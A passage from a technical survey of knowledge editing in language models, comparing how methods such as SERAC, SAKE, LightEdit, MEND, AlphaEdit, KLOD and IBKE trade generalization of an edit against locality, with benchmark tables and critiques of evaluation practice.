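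Storing more edits makes false triggers more likely, because an unrelated query has to score below the threshold for every edit to avoid triggering one. At a threshold of 0.5, a random question in the example has a 0.13% chance of triggering any given edit. With 1,000 stored edits, it has a 74% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the scores are independent. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts this to about 3%. Raising it to 0.7 cuts it to 0.03%, but the gate then misses 16% of paraphrases. Real scores aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a threshold that works for ten edits may well be too low for ten thousand.

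*HoReN* (2026) identifies the same weak point in lifelong editors that keep a codebook. They store edits faithfully, but as the codebook grows they fail to activate the right one for a paraphrase. HoReN compares vectors by direction only, then moves the query one step towards the stored keys before deciding whether an edit applies. It takes only one step because repeating the step until the query settled would draw even unrelated queries to a stored edit. With 50,000 zsRE edits, its reliability, generalization and locality all stayed above 0.89. That is a large number of edits for a gate to handle, though zsRE usually tests locality with random questions.

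### Measured tradeoffs

Some papers have varied a gate's threshold and measured both generalization and locality. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) represents a text edit by about 100 generated paraphrases instead of one prompt. It records the model's final-layer vectors for these prompts with and without added context that makes the model give the new answer, then fits a linear map from the vectors without the context to those with it. At query time, the gate applies the map if the query's embedding is within a threshold distance of the centre of the paraphrases' embeddings.

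On 150 CounterFact edits, raising the threshold increased the paraphrase score and lowered the score on prompts that should not change, as in the invented example. Scialanga and colleagues chose a threshold of 6.75 for CounterFact, but 5.5 and 5.3 for the two models they tested on RippleEdits. A model in use would receive both kinds of question mixed together, so it could not have a separate threshold for each.

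SAKE still did well against ROME on CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL it scored 84.9% on paraphrases to ROME's 73.7%, and 84.5% on specificity to ROME's 82.7%. On Llama-2-7B it scored 14 points higher than ROME on paraphrases but 8 points lower on specificity. As with SERAC, much depended on what happened after the gate opened. Replacing the fitted map with a constant shift behind the same gate cut GPT-2 XL's paraphrase score to 35.5%.

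Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BalancEdit*, object to using one radius for every edit, because some facts should reach further than others. Renaming a breed, for example, affects questions about many more cats than renaming one cat. Their method, which edits models that answer questions about images, sets each edit's radius using two samples. One pairs the original image with a reworded question and should be in scope. The other replaces the image with a black rectangle and should be out of scope. The radius is a weighted mix of the distances from the edit's key to the two samples.

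For example, an edit might rename HP computers as Lenovo. The edited model should then answer "Lenovo" for a photograph of another HP computer, but still answer "Dell" for a photograph of a Dell. The table shows results for such edits on MiniGPT-4, using a dataset whose locality questions resemble the edits.

| How the radius is set | New answer on related images | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Black image only | 95.2% | 16.3% |
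| Mix of both samples | 76.5% | 53.1% |
| Reworded question only | 24.2% | 100% |
| GRACE, for comparison | 29.5% | 100% |

These results show a steep tradeoff, with GRACE at one extreme. The mixed radius is a better compromise than either extreme, but it still changes almost half of the answers that should stay the same. On an older dataset with randomly chosen locality questions, the same method scored 98.9% and 71.7%. The datasets also differ in other ways, including image quality, so the harder questions may not explain the whole gap.

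*ScopeEdit*, another method for image-and-text models, changes the model's weights and applies its gate when the edit is written, so nothing checks later queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, first examined an earlier weight editor on LLaVA-v1.5. Among edits that succeeded on the request itself, 62.2% had the intended reach, 28.6% failed to carry over to reworded questions or altered images, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% did both. The threshold was higher for locality (0.95) than for generalization (0.8), yet edits that spread too little were still about four times as common as edits that spread too far.

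ScopeEdit divides each weight change into a local part, which it always writes, and a shared part meant to carry the edit across text and images. It multiplies the shared part by

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\beta(\cos(t, v) - \tau)\big) \cdot \frac{\min(\|t\|, \|v\|)}{\max(\|t\|, \|v\|)}.$$

Here $t$ and $v$ are the key vectors produced by the edit's text and image, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ set the steepness and position of the threshold. The edit spreads widely only if the two vectors point in the same direction and are similarly strong.

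After 100 captioning edits to LLaVA, the gated version gave the new answer on 86.5% of altered images, with locality of 98.2% on text and 91.6% on images. Leaving the gate fully open raised the score on altered images to 89.8% but lowered locality to 95.0% on text and 89.8% on images. The gate therefore traded a little generalization for a little locality. Merging the two parts lowered all three scores, with the score on altered images falling to 78.4%, so separating the parts helped more than the gate did.

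SERAC, one of the baselines in those experiments, scored 92.3% for locality on text questions but 20.8% on questions with images after 100 visual question-answering edits to LLaVA. Its classifier was designed for text, which probably explains the gap, since two questions with the same wording can be about different pictures.

### Gates in recent lifelong editors

Recent systems often decide whether an edit applies by processing the query and the stored edit together. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which works on text. LightEdit retrieves the five stored facts most similar to the query. A classifier then processes each fact alongside the query and keeps those with a relevance of at least 0.5. The system adds these facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token.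 If no facts pass, the unedited model answers.

They compared it with other editors by making 1,000 edits, one after another, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. LTE and RECIPE also retrieve stored edits but need much more training. LTE fine-tunes the model to use retrieved edits, and RECIPE trains prompts that carry the edits.

| Method | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality |
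|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.0% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| GRACE | 27.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit | 57.3% | 37.9% | 64.1% | 53.3% |
| LTE | 71.3% | 69.0% | 85.6% | 79.5% |
| RECIPE | 91.6% | 97.5% | 80.0% | 61.1% |
| LightEdit | 94.8% | 99.7% | 81.4% | 97.8% |

GRACE kept its perfect locality by hardly editing the model. On zsRE, its reliability was 28.5% both before and after editing. LightEdit scored high on both locality and generalization. Removing its classifier cut zsRE locality from 99.7% to 46.1%, and also cut generalization from 94.8% to 91.1%. Admitting only relevant facts to the prompt seems to help the model answer in-scope questions too, perhaps because irrelevant facts distract the model.

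The gates also preserved the model's other abilities. On four general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unedited model averaged 60.9%. It averaged the same after editing with GRACE and 61.1% after LightEdit, but 23.3% after AlphaEdit, which changes the weights.

A gate that works on one dataset may not work on another. RECIPE's locality was 97.5% on zsRE, 61.1% on CounterFact and 56.8% on RippleEdits, and Jung and colleagues attribute such drops to test data that differs from RECIPE's training data. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) chooses its gate separately for each dataset, using a small trained network for CounterFact and similarity between embeddings for zsRE and MQuAKE. That is reasonable when the test data is known in advance, but it suggests that no single gate was best on all three datasets.

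Some systems separate finding an edit from deciding whether to use it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) does this for images and text, with one step that proposes a stored edit and another that verifies its scope, because even the closest stored edit may be irrelevant. Choosing the right edit also gets harder as edits accumulate. After 3,000 zsRE edits, a version of WISE with several side memories had 100% locality, but its average across reliability, generalization and locality was 73%, against 82% when an oracle always picked the right memory. Wrong choices therefore lowered reliability and generalization by about 13 points each.

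### Consequences that look unlike the request

The evidence for gates is strongest on unrelated inputs, where they avoid the gradual damage that repeated weight changes cause. It is much weaker on an edit's consequences, which may look less like the edit request than an out-of-scope neighbour does. Suppose the consequences in the invented example have scores centred on 0.4. For the gate to recognize 84% of them, the threshold has to fall to 0.3, where the gate also opens for 99.9% of hard neighbours and 16% of random questions. No threshold on that score gives an acceptable result, because hard neighbours generally score higher than consequences.

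SERAC's 85.5% on hard in-scope inputs is weak evidence that this problem is manageable, because many of those inputs reuse the request's names, as in "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which gives the classifier an obvious clue. In tests by Yao and colleagues, SERAC scored only 5.5% on questions that needed a second fact, although its small answering model may partly explain the low score.

The designers of these methods acknowledge this limitation. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example that if an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, GRACE would not update the answer about the second-to-last pandemic. When a gate misses a consequence like this, the base model gives its old answer, so the system can output both that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that it is in France.

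An example from Guo and colleagues shows why even a better comparison of the edit's text with the question's might not be enough. After an edit makes Elon Musk the head of X, the answer to "Which social app is headed by the leader of SpaceX?" should change, but only because Musk leads SpaceX, which neither the edit nor the question states. If someone else led SpaceX, the edit would not apply, even though both texts would be the same. A gate therefore needs to contain that fact or have access to a model that does.

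SAKE partly addresses this problem by generating some consequences in advance and including them in its set of prompts. On RippleEdits questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new object, it scored 50.0% on GPT-2 XL and 44.3% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 38.6% and 27.5% for ROME. The method covers only the consequences that a model generates or a human expert supplies, and Scialanga and colleagues say that it can't easily include reversed relations.

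Jung and colleagues define generalization as giving the new object in response to a paraphrase, so LightEdit's 96.3% generalization on RippleEdits doesn't show whether the gate would recognize a question whose right answer is "Italy".

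## Training edits to generalize and stay local

A scope gate can hold an edit back after someone has stored it. A method that changes the weights has no such second chance, so it has to build both goals into the edit itself. The usual way is to look for weights that minimize a loss with two parts:

$$L = \sum_{(x,y) \in S} -\log p_e(y \mid x) \; + \; c \sum_{x \in U} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_e(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

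The set $S$ contains the edit request and other inputs whose answers should change, each paired with its new answer. The set $U$ contains inputs for which the model's output should stay the same, and $c$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes to those outputs. As before, $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities given by the original and edited models.

The two sets contain everything the loss "knows" about the edit's scope, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

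| Examples | For the Eiffel Tower edit | What they teach |
|---|---|---|
| Request only, in $S$ | "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes Rome | The new answer to one wording |
| Paraphrases, in $S$ | "In which city does the Eiffel Tower stand?" becomes Rome | The wording doesn't matter |
| Consequences, in $S$ | The tower's country becomes Italy | The new fact combines with others |
| Random questions, in $U$ | Messi's team stays the same | The model as a whole should survive |
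| Neighbouring subjects, in $U$ | The Louvre stays in Paris | The edit is about the tower |
| Other attributes, in $U$ | The completion date stays 1889 | The edit is about location |

If $U$ holds only random questions, a model could learn to place every building in Paris in Rome with almost no penalty. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) has a subtler gap in its training. It trains a text encoder to place paraphrases close to their own edit request and far from other requests. This separates the tower edit from other stored edits, but not from questions about the Louvre when no stored edit concerns it, so the method needs a separate gate for those questions.

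### When a method shifts the frontier

Raising $c$ usually improves locality but reduces generalization. Plotting the two scores for every setting of a method gives a curve whose outer edge is the frontier, where neither score can rise without the other falling. A new method might only reach a different point on that curve, or it might move the curve outwards.

To count as shifting the trade-off between generalization and locality, a method should improve one without worsening the other, at equal reliability and on hard test inputs. If reliability differs, a failed edit can look local, and easy inputs can hide errors on either goal.

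Testing two editing methods at one setting each often can't show which is better. If one scores 60% on both generalization and locality, and the other scores 50% on generalization and 80% on locality, each is better on one goal. Ranking them requires adjusting the first method until it matches the second on one goal, then comparing their scores on the other.

### How MEND learns to edit

Mitchell and colleagues apply the combined loss before any real edit arrives. They train MEND's editor network on a large set of practice edits, repeating these steps:

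1. Draw an edit request with its new answer, a rephrasing of the request, and an unrelated input.
2. Compute the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the request. For each token, a weight matrix's gradient is a product $gu^T$, where $u$ is the vector entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output.
3. Pass $u$ and $g$ through the editor network, which returns altered vectors $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{g}$. Subtract a multiple of $\tilde{g}\tilde{u}^T$, summed over tokens, from the weights.
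4. Compute the edited model's loss on the rephrasing, multiply it by 0.1, and add the KL divergence on the unrelated input.
5. Adjust the editor network to reduce this total, then start again from the original weights.

Splitting the gradient into two vectors, $u$ and $g$, makes the method practical. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but the two vectors together have only 20,000. After training, the editor needs only the request.

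Step 4 scores the editor on the rephrasing, not the request, so it can't succeed by memorizing one wording. But what it learns depends on the practice data. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues made rephrasings by translating questions into another language and back. For text generation, they cut off the beginning of a passage, which teaches the editor to ignore missing context but teaches it little about rewording.

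On that generation task with GPT-J, MEND had 88% edit success and raised the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token) by 0.031. Fine-tuning had 80% edit success and raised perplexity by 0.125. Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning reduced the perplexity increase only to 0.109 and cut edit success to 36%. MEND was better on both measures, but edit success combines reliability with generalization, and locality was measured on random text.

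Trained editors do worse on harder inputs. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the president of Mexico, a small T5 model also named him as vice president. Training on randomly drawn questions would rarely penalize that mistake. The mistake is consistent with MEND's results on CounterFact, where the neighbourhood score fell by about as much as the paraphrase score rose.

### AlphaEdit's projection

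*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects other knowledge by restricting where a weight change can act, instead of adding a penalty for each protected answer. It finds the eigenvectors of $C = KK^T$, the matrix of stored keys in ROME's formula. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that the stored keys use heavily. AlphaEdit keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold, as the columns of $U_0$, and forms the projection

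$$P = U_0U_0^T, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K \approx WK.$$

Multiplying by $P$ removes the heavily used directions from any key, so the weight change $\Delta P$ barely affects the stored values. AlphaEdit then chooses $\Delta$ to give the edited keys their new values, while penalizing large changes and disruption of earlier edits.

For a first, single edit, the solution gives another key $k_j$ this fraction of the change at the edited key $k_e$:

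$$\frac{k_e^T P k_j}{k_e^T P k_e}.$$

This is ROME's interference share with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. ROME gives heavily used directions a low weight, while AlphaEdit gives them none.

In an invented example, stored keys mostly use the first of three coordinates, so $P$ removes it. The tower's key is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity before projection is 0.64, but the Louvre receives none of the edit's change. A paraphrase with the key (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) receives 83% of the change, while one with the key (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) receives only 17%, because it resembles the request mainly in the coordinate that $P$ removed. The projection can improve locality without hurting generalization, or hurt both, depending on which directions the paraphrases and neighbours share with the request.

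Measured results are just as mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, compared AlphaEdit with ROME on CounterFact, where both had reliability near 99%. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored higher than ROME on both generalization (62.6% against 46.7%) and locality (98.6% against 95.9%). On GPT-J, its locality was higher (98.6% against 93.9%) but its generalization was lower (63.3% against 83.8%). In the earlier comparison of 2,000 simultaneous edits, AlphaEdit scored below MEMIT on both goals under the newer locality measures.

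### Adding a neighbour

Standard fine-tuning can use the combined loss without added components. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), Gangadhar and Stratos trained on paraphrases of each edit request and on unedited facts, including some similar to the edited ones. They argue that this preserves neighbouring facts better than specialized editors do.

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, brought the idea to locate-then-edit methods. They first repeated MEMIT on the same facts, because its approximate update often falls short of its target value. They then changed the search for that value. The search still looks for a change that makes the model answer "Rome" for the tower, but it also rewards "Paris" for one neighbour, such as the Louvre, with the same change applied.

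The table shows their results for 739 CounterFact facts on GPT-2 XL. An answer counts as right only if it is the model's most probable next token.

| Method | Passes | Reliability | Generalization | Neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1 | 87% | 30% | 56% |
| MEMIT | 3 | 99% | 38% | 50% |
| With one neighbour | 1 | 78% | 22% | 87% |
| With one neighbour | 3 | 99% | 36% | 84% |
| With one neighbour after random text | 2 | 99% | 38% | 77% |

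Repeating MEMIT moved it along the trade-off between generalization and locality, raising generalization by 8 points and lowering neighbour accuracy by 6. Reliability rose too, by 12 points, so the extra passes mostly made the edits stronger.

Adding a neighbour had a much larger effect. After three passes, it raised neighbour accuracy by 34 points and lowered generalization by 2, which narrowly misses the standard for a shift. The version that put random text before the neighbour prompt met that standard after two passes, matching plain MEMIT's reliability and generalization with neighbour accuracy 27 points higher. On CounterFact's own, looser score, however, its generalization was 2 points lower than plain MEMIT's.

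GPT-J shows both patterns. One pass of PMET with a neighbour kept reliability at 99% and generalization at 72% while raising neighbour accuracy from 65% to 75%. Two passes of MEMIT raised neighbour accuracy from 63% to 81%, but generalization fell from 79% to 75%. On Llama-2-7B, too many passes made the results worse. After two passes of PMET with a neighbour, reliability and neighbour accuracy were each 2 or 3 points higher than without a neighbour, but by the tenth pass reliability had fallen from 96% to 62% and neighbour accuracy from 73% to 26%.

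These gains are consistent with the limit set by key similarity. The Louvre's key still picks up part of the tower's value change, but the search chose a change that does less harm there. The test neighbours were new to the editor, though each had the same relation and original answer as the training neighbour. Baghel and colleagues didn't test other attributes of the edited subject, so their results show the shift for only one kind of hard input.

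### KLOD

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, improve locality without adding any neighbours or paraphrases. They change what fine-tuning does to the request itself. The standard loss keeps pushing the new answer's probability towards 1, and it doesn't matter to that loss how the other answers' probabilities change relative to one another. KLOD replaces it with three terms:

- A target term pushes up the new answer's probability $q$ until it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85. Its size is $\max\big(0, \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\big)$, so it disappears once the answer is likely enough.
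- A non-target term removes the new answer, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and penalizes their KL divergence from the original model's.
- A prefix term penalizes any change in the model's predictions within the prompt, before the answer begins.

Suppose the original model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at 0.70, "the" at 0.20, "Rome" at 0.02 and everything else at 0.08. The ideal KLOD edit raises "Rome" to 0.85 and shrinks the rest in proportion, with "Paris" falling to about 0.107, "the" to 0.031 and everything else to 0.012. A full KL penalty would penalize the intended increase in "Rome".

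Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training one MLP matrix on the whole set for 25 rounds. LocFT-BF trains the matrix this way using the standard loss, and OVERTONE smooths the target for each token. Locality here is the share of answer tokens on which the edited and original models agree.

| Method | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | zsRE reliability | zsRE generalization | zsRE locality |
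|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 83.4% | 74.8% | 36.1% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 89.2% | 51.2% |
| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 58.1% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 88.4% | 51.0% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 86.5% |

The two fine-tuning baselines changed nearly every prediction on CounterFact's locality prompts. KLOD left almost 45% of these predictions unchanged but scored 8 to 11 points lower on generalization, which Jeong and colleagues call a trade-off.

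That verdict understates KLOD's results because it covers only one setting. With the threshold raised to almost 1, KLOD reached 62.4% generalization and 19.5% locality, beating both baselines on both goals. In a reliability test on 500 requests without teacher forcing, KLOD at this setting gave the new answer 99.6% of the time, the same as OVERTONE and 0.2 points below LocFT-BF. Changing the threshold trades generalization against locality, but the whole measured frontier lies beyond the baselines' results.

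Two other comparisons support this. On Qwen2.5-7B, the normal setting beat LocFT-BF on both CounterFact goals, with 68.1% against 55.2% for generalization and 29.5% against 8.1% for locality. Jeong and colleagues also compared KLOD with the standard loss plus a stopping threshold, keeping the preservation terms and adjusting them until generalization was about equal. Locality was then 44.8% with KLOD and 37.5% with the alternative.

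KLOD still shows a clear tradeoff between generalization and locality. Increasing the weight of the non-target term from 0.2 to 0.8 raised locality on Llama from 35.3% to 47.4% and lowered generalization from 48.2% to 45.1%. The two also trade off as the number of edits grows. On Qwen, going from 500 to 3,000 edits raised generalization from 56.3% to 68.1% and lowered locality from 44.9% to 29.5%.

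Much of the damage may come from general disruption or interference between edits, rather than from an edit reaching its own neighbours. With KLOD's target term alone, 98% of predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts changed after 3,000 edits, but only 19 points of that were switches to the corresponding edit's new answer. A method that reduces the other changes can improve locality without setting the scope of any single edit more accurately.

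### IBKE outside its training domain

The Information Bottleneck Knowledge Editor (IBKE), designed by Chen, Wang and colleagues, is a trained editor network like MEND. It also starts from the two parts of the fine-tuning gradient, but compresses them into a short, noisy summary before computing the weight change. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + L_{\text{loc}} + \beta L_{\text{comp}}.$$

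The first two terms are the familiar ones for in-scope answers and unrelated inputs. The third penalizes information in the summary, measured by how far the summary's distribution is from random noise. A compressed enough summary is meant to keep what matters for the edit's scope and drop details peculiar to the training data.

Chen, Wang and colleagues treat generalization and locality like recall and precision and combine them in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. A higher F1 score doesn't prove that a method has reduced the trade-off between them. For example, moving from 50% generalization and 90% locality to 70% on both raises F1 from 64% to 70%, but lowers locality by 20 points.

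Their scoring is also lenient. An answer token counts toward generalization if it is among the edited model's five most probable tokens, and the original answer counts toward locality by the same rule. An edit that put "Rome" in the top five for every building and kept "Paris" there would score perfectly on both. Because the two goals hardly compete under this rule, it can hide a tradeoff between them.

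IBKE and MEND were trained on UniEdit, a large set of edits from 25 fields of knowledge whose test questions include aliases, reversed relations and chains of facts. On UniEdit's own test questions with GPT-2 XL, IBKE generalized much better than MEND (96.9% against 68.9%), while its locality was half a point lower (97.5% against 98.0%). In a smaller experiment, editors were trained on one field and tested on others. Compression added more than 3.5 points of generalization in nearly every field and usually improved locality a little, so it seems to make the editor less dependent on its training field.

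CounterFact is a harder test of transfer because its facts are deliberately false. The table includes versions trained with 512 extra examples from each of CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL reliability | GPT-2 XL generalization | GPT-2 XL locality | Qwen3-8B reliability | Qwen3-8B generalization | Qwen3-8B locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.1% | 62.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
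| MEND | 97.7% | 43.3% | 83.4% | 93.0% | 45.4% | 83.5% |
| MEND, extra examples | 97.7% | 76.7% | 89.2% | 94.9% | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| IBKE | 96.1% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 91.7% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| IBKE, extra examples | 97.2% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

Without the extra examples, IBKE had worse generalization and locality than AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL. On Qwen3-8B, its generalization was 10 points higher than AlphaEdit's, but its locality was 22 points lower and its reliability was also lower. Neither result shows a shift in the trade-off. Compared with MEND, IBKE also had better generalization but worse locality on both models.

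The extra examples improved generalization and locality for both editors. The clearest case is MEND on GPT-2 XL, where generalization rose by 33 points and locality by 6 while reliability stayed at 97.7%. Only the examples had changed, not MEND's design. However, CounterFact's prompts follow templates, so the editors may have learned patterns specific to that dataset rather than how far edits should reach in general.

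## Whether an edit fixes the answers to questions it never mentions

Extra examples helped both goals in those experiments, but no set of examples covers every question someone might ask. Ye and colleagues argue that an edit request by itself leaves the answers to all other questions open. They call this an identifiability problem, because the request doesn't determine which of many possible edited models is the right one.

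### Two models that fit the same request

An editor that sees only the request tries to reduce a loss such as

$$-\ln p_e(\text{Rome} \mid \text{The Eiffel Tower is in}).$$

Suppose two edited models both give "Rome" a probability of 0.98 here. The loss is about 0.02 for each, whatever they answer elsewhere.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The edit request | Rome | Rome |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | France |
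| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | 1889 | Rome |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Rome |

Model B is wrong on everything except the request, but it has the same loss as model A. In general, if $p$ is the distribution of the text in the request, fitting that text means minimizing $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_e)$. A prompt with zero probability under $p$ adds nothing to this divergence, so the model can complete it in any way without changing the loss.

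The last two rows concern locality, so the argument applies to locality too. An editor can rule out model B by including the Louvre among the examples to preserve, but that doesn't constrain the model's answers about Notre-Dame.

The choice between A and B therefore depends on the original model and on the editing method's built-in tendencies (its inductive biases). One is to start from the original weights and change them only slightly, which is probably why most answers stay the same after an edit. Others are accidental, like the learning rate copied from ROME in many methods.

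The argument shows that generalization isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't make it unlikely. All learning from limited text leaves the same gap, and models often generalize anyway. Gao and colleagues edited Qwen3-32B with realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive, using fictional people as the replacements. After ROME, the model answered 90.3% of the edit requests correctly but only 3.0% of the multi-hop questions, which combine a new fact with others. After plain fine-tuning on reworded questions about each fact, it answered 86.5% of the multi-hop questions, although the training had included none. Both times, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning had the advantage of several wordings, but the solutions it tends to find clearly suited these questions better.

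### Three ways to narrow the choice

One remedy is to train on more text, so that the country question is no longer new, but Ye and colleagues object that this is expensive. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. The documents were written as if the fact were true, and generating them cost about $80 per fact. The models typically began to answer in line with the false fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents strengthened the effect. With the number of documents fixed, using more kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the fact in answering indirect ones.

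Another remedy is to design the preferences by hand, as ROME and MEMIT do by tying an edit to the subject's last token. Ye and colleagues consider such designs ambiguous and give subject overfitting as their main example.

An editor network such as MEND instead learns which weight changes to favor. It learns from the right answers to practice questions, so it is limited by which questions are chosen. Ye and colleagues say that this kind of learning requires a supply of well-edited models, which nobody has, but that seems wrong about MEND, because its training doesn't use finished edited models as examples.

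### Combining facts while answering

Ye and colleagues propose leaving the consequences to the model. Treat each relation as a function, so that the edit sets $\varphi_{\text{city}}(\text{Eiffel Tower}) = \text{Rome}$. The model already has $\varphi_{\text{country}}(\text{Rome}) = \text{Italy}$. If it also has a general procedure for chaining such functions, it can compute

$$\varphi_{\text{country}}(\varphi_{\text{city}}(\text{Eiffel Tower})) = \text{Italy}$$

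without any example about the tower's country. The edit has to supply only the first value, provided that it leaves the other function and the procedure intact. They call this compositional generalization.

Writing out the intermediate step makes such chaining much easier. Once the model has written that the tower is in Rome, "Rome" is part of the text, and the model can retrieve the country as it would for any other mention of the city. A model that names the country immediately must first retrieve Rome internally, then look up Rome's country in the remaining layers.

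Edited models often fail to answer two-step questions even when they know both facts. He et al. edited the first fact of such questions at layer 5 of GPT-J and prompted the model to answer directly. It correctly answered over 90% of questions about each fact separately, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions. When the edited fact came second, it correctly answered only 3.9%. In that case, the computation may already have passed the edited layer by the time the model recalls the first fact.

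Layer order is at most part of the explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models could combine two separately learned facts when they reasoned step by step, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help.

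Most edits are closer to another of their experiments, in which the second fact came from the model's original training. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of those two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate answer. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones when asked about them separately, so it missed many questions even though it could recall both facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the internal vector that makes a model output "Rome" doesn't always work for looking up facts about Rome, a problem the model avoids when it writes the word out first.

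### The chat experiment

Ye and colleagues tested their proposal on EVOKE, the benchmark they had also used to measure overfitting. They made one edit at a time with each of four editors, then asked the edited models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, without instructing them to reason. For example, after changing Spike Hughes's birthplace to Philadelphia, they asked which famous food is associated with the city he comes from. The expected answer is cheesesteaks.

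Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply for factuality from 0 to 5. A reply got 5 if it clearly used the new fact and drew a conclusion that followed from it. It got 0 if it used the old fact, rejected the new one or was empty. The table shows the average grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Editor | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
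| Unedited | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

After ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero. Ye and colleagues see this as nearly all-or-nothing, with the model either completing the chain of reasoning or failing to use the new fact. When the edited model answered correctly, it worked through the steps in order 81.3% of the time, compared with 75% for the unedited model. In the other correct replies, it mostly gave the answer immediately and sometimes explained the intermediate step afterwards.

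People graded 100 of the replies by the same rubric. Their average factuality score was 3.17, compared with 3.21 for the AI judge, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.88. The judge therefore applied the rubric much as people did, but the rubric itself has some peculiarities.

The unedited scores are low by design, because a model that answers correctly from the old fact gets zero. They confirm that the new answers come from the edit, but they don't measure how well each model handles multi-hop questions in general. Testing the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell how many of ROME's failures come from the edit and how many from a missing second fact.

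The rubric also gives partial credit, so a model that overfits to the subject can earn 2 or 3 points for a reply that mentions Philadelphia but not the food. The share of replies with full marks, 56.7%, is therefore a safer estimate of success than the average score of 65.8.

Two of the three sample replies in the paper, all from Qwen3.5-9B after MEMIT, are less convincing than they appear. One edit made German the official language of "English plural", which is a point of grammar, not a place. The model correctly classified the official language as Germanic, but English is Germanic too, so the answer would have been the same without the edit. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play by Federico García Lorca, to Tamil. The model correctly listed places where Tamil is official, but it also described the play as a Tamil epic poem.

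### How much the test format explains

RippleEdits and the usual portability scores test whether a model produces the answer without reasoning first. If models normally reason before answering, those tests understate what an edited model can do in use. Ye and colleagues conclude that the poor generalization in earlier papers is closely tied to testing for direct answers.

Their experiment can't measure the size of that effect because they didn't ask the chat models to answer without reasoning. Their completion test used the same questions, but it recorded only how often the new object was more probable than the right answer (30.2% for ROME on Qwen3.5-9B), which is a different quantity from the judge's score.

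The 2023 paper *MQuAKE* made a more direct comparison, by testing the same edited models with and without step-by-step prompting. For GPT-J, on false facts and on real changes:

| Editor | False facts, direct | False facts, step by step | Real changes, direct | Real changes, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | 40.5% | 39.5% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| MEND | 8.0% | 11.7% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
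| ROME | 7.4% | 19.9% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 7.0% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

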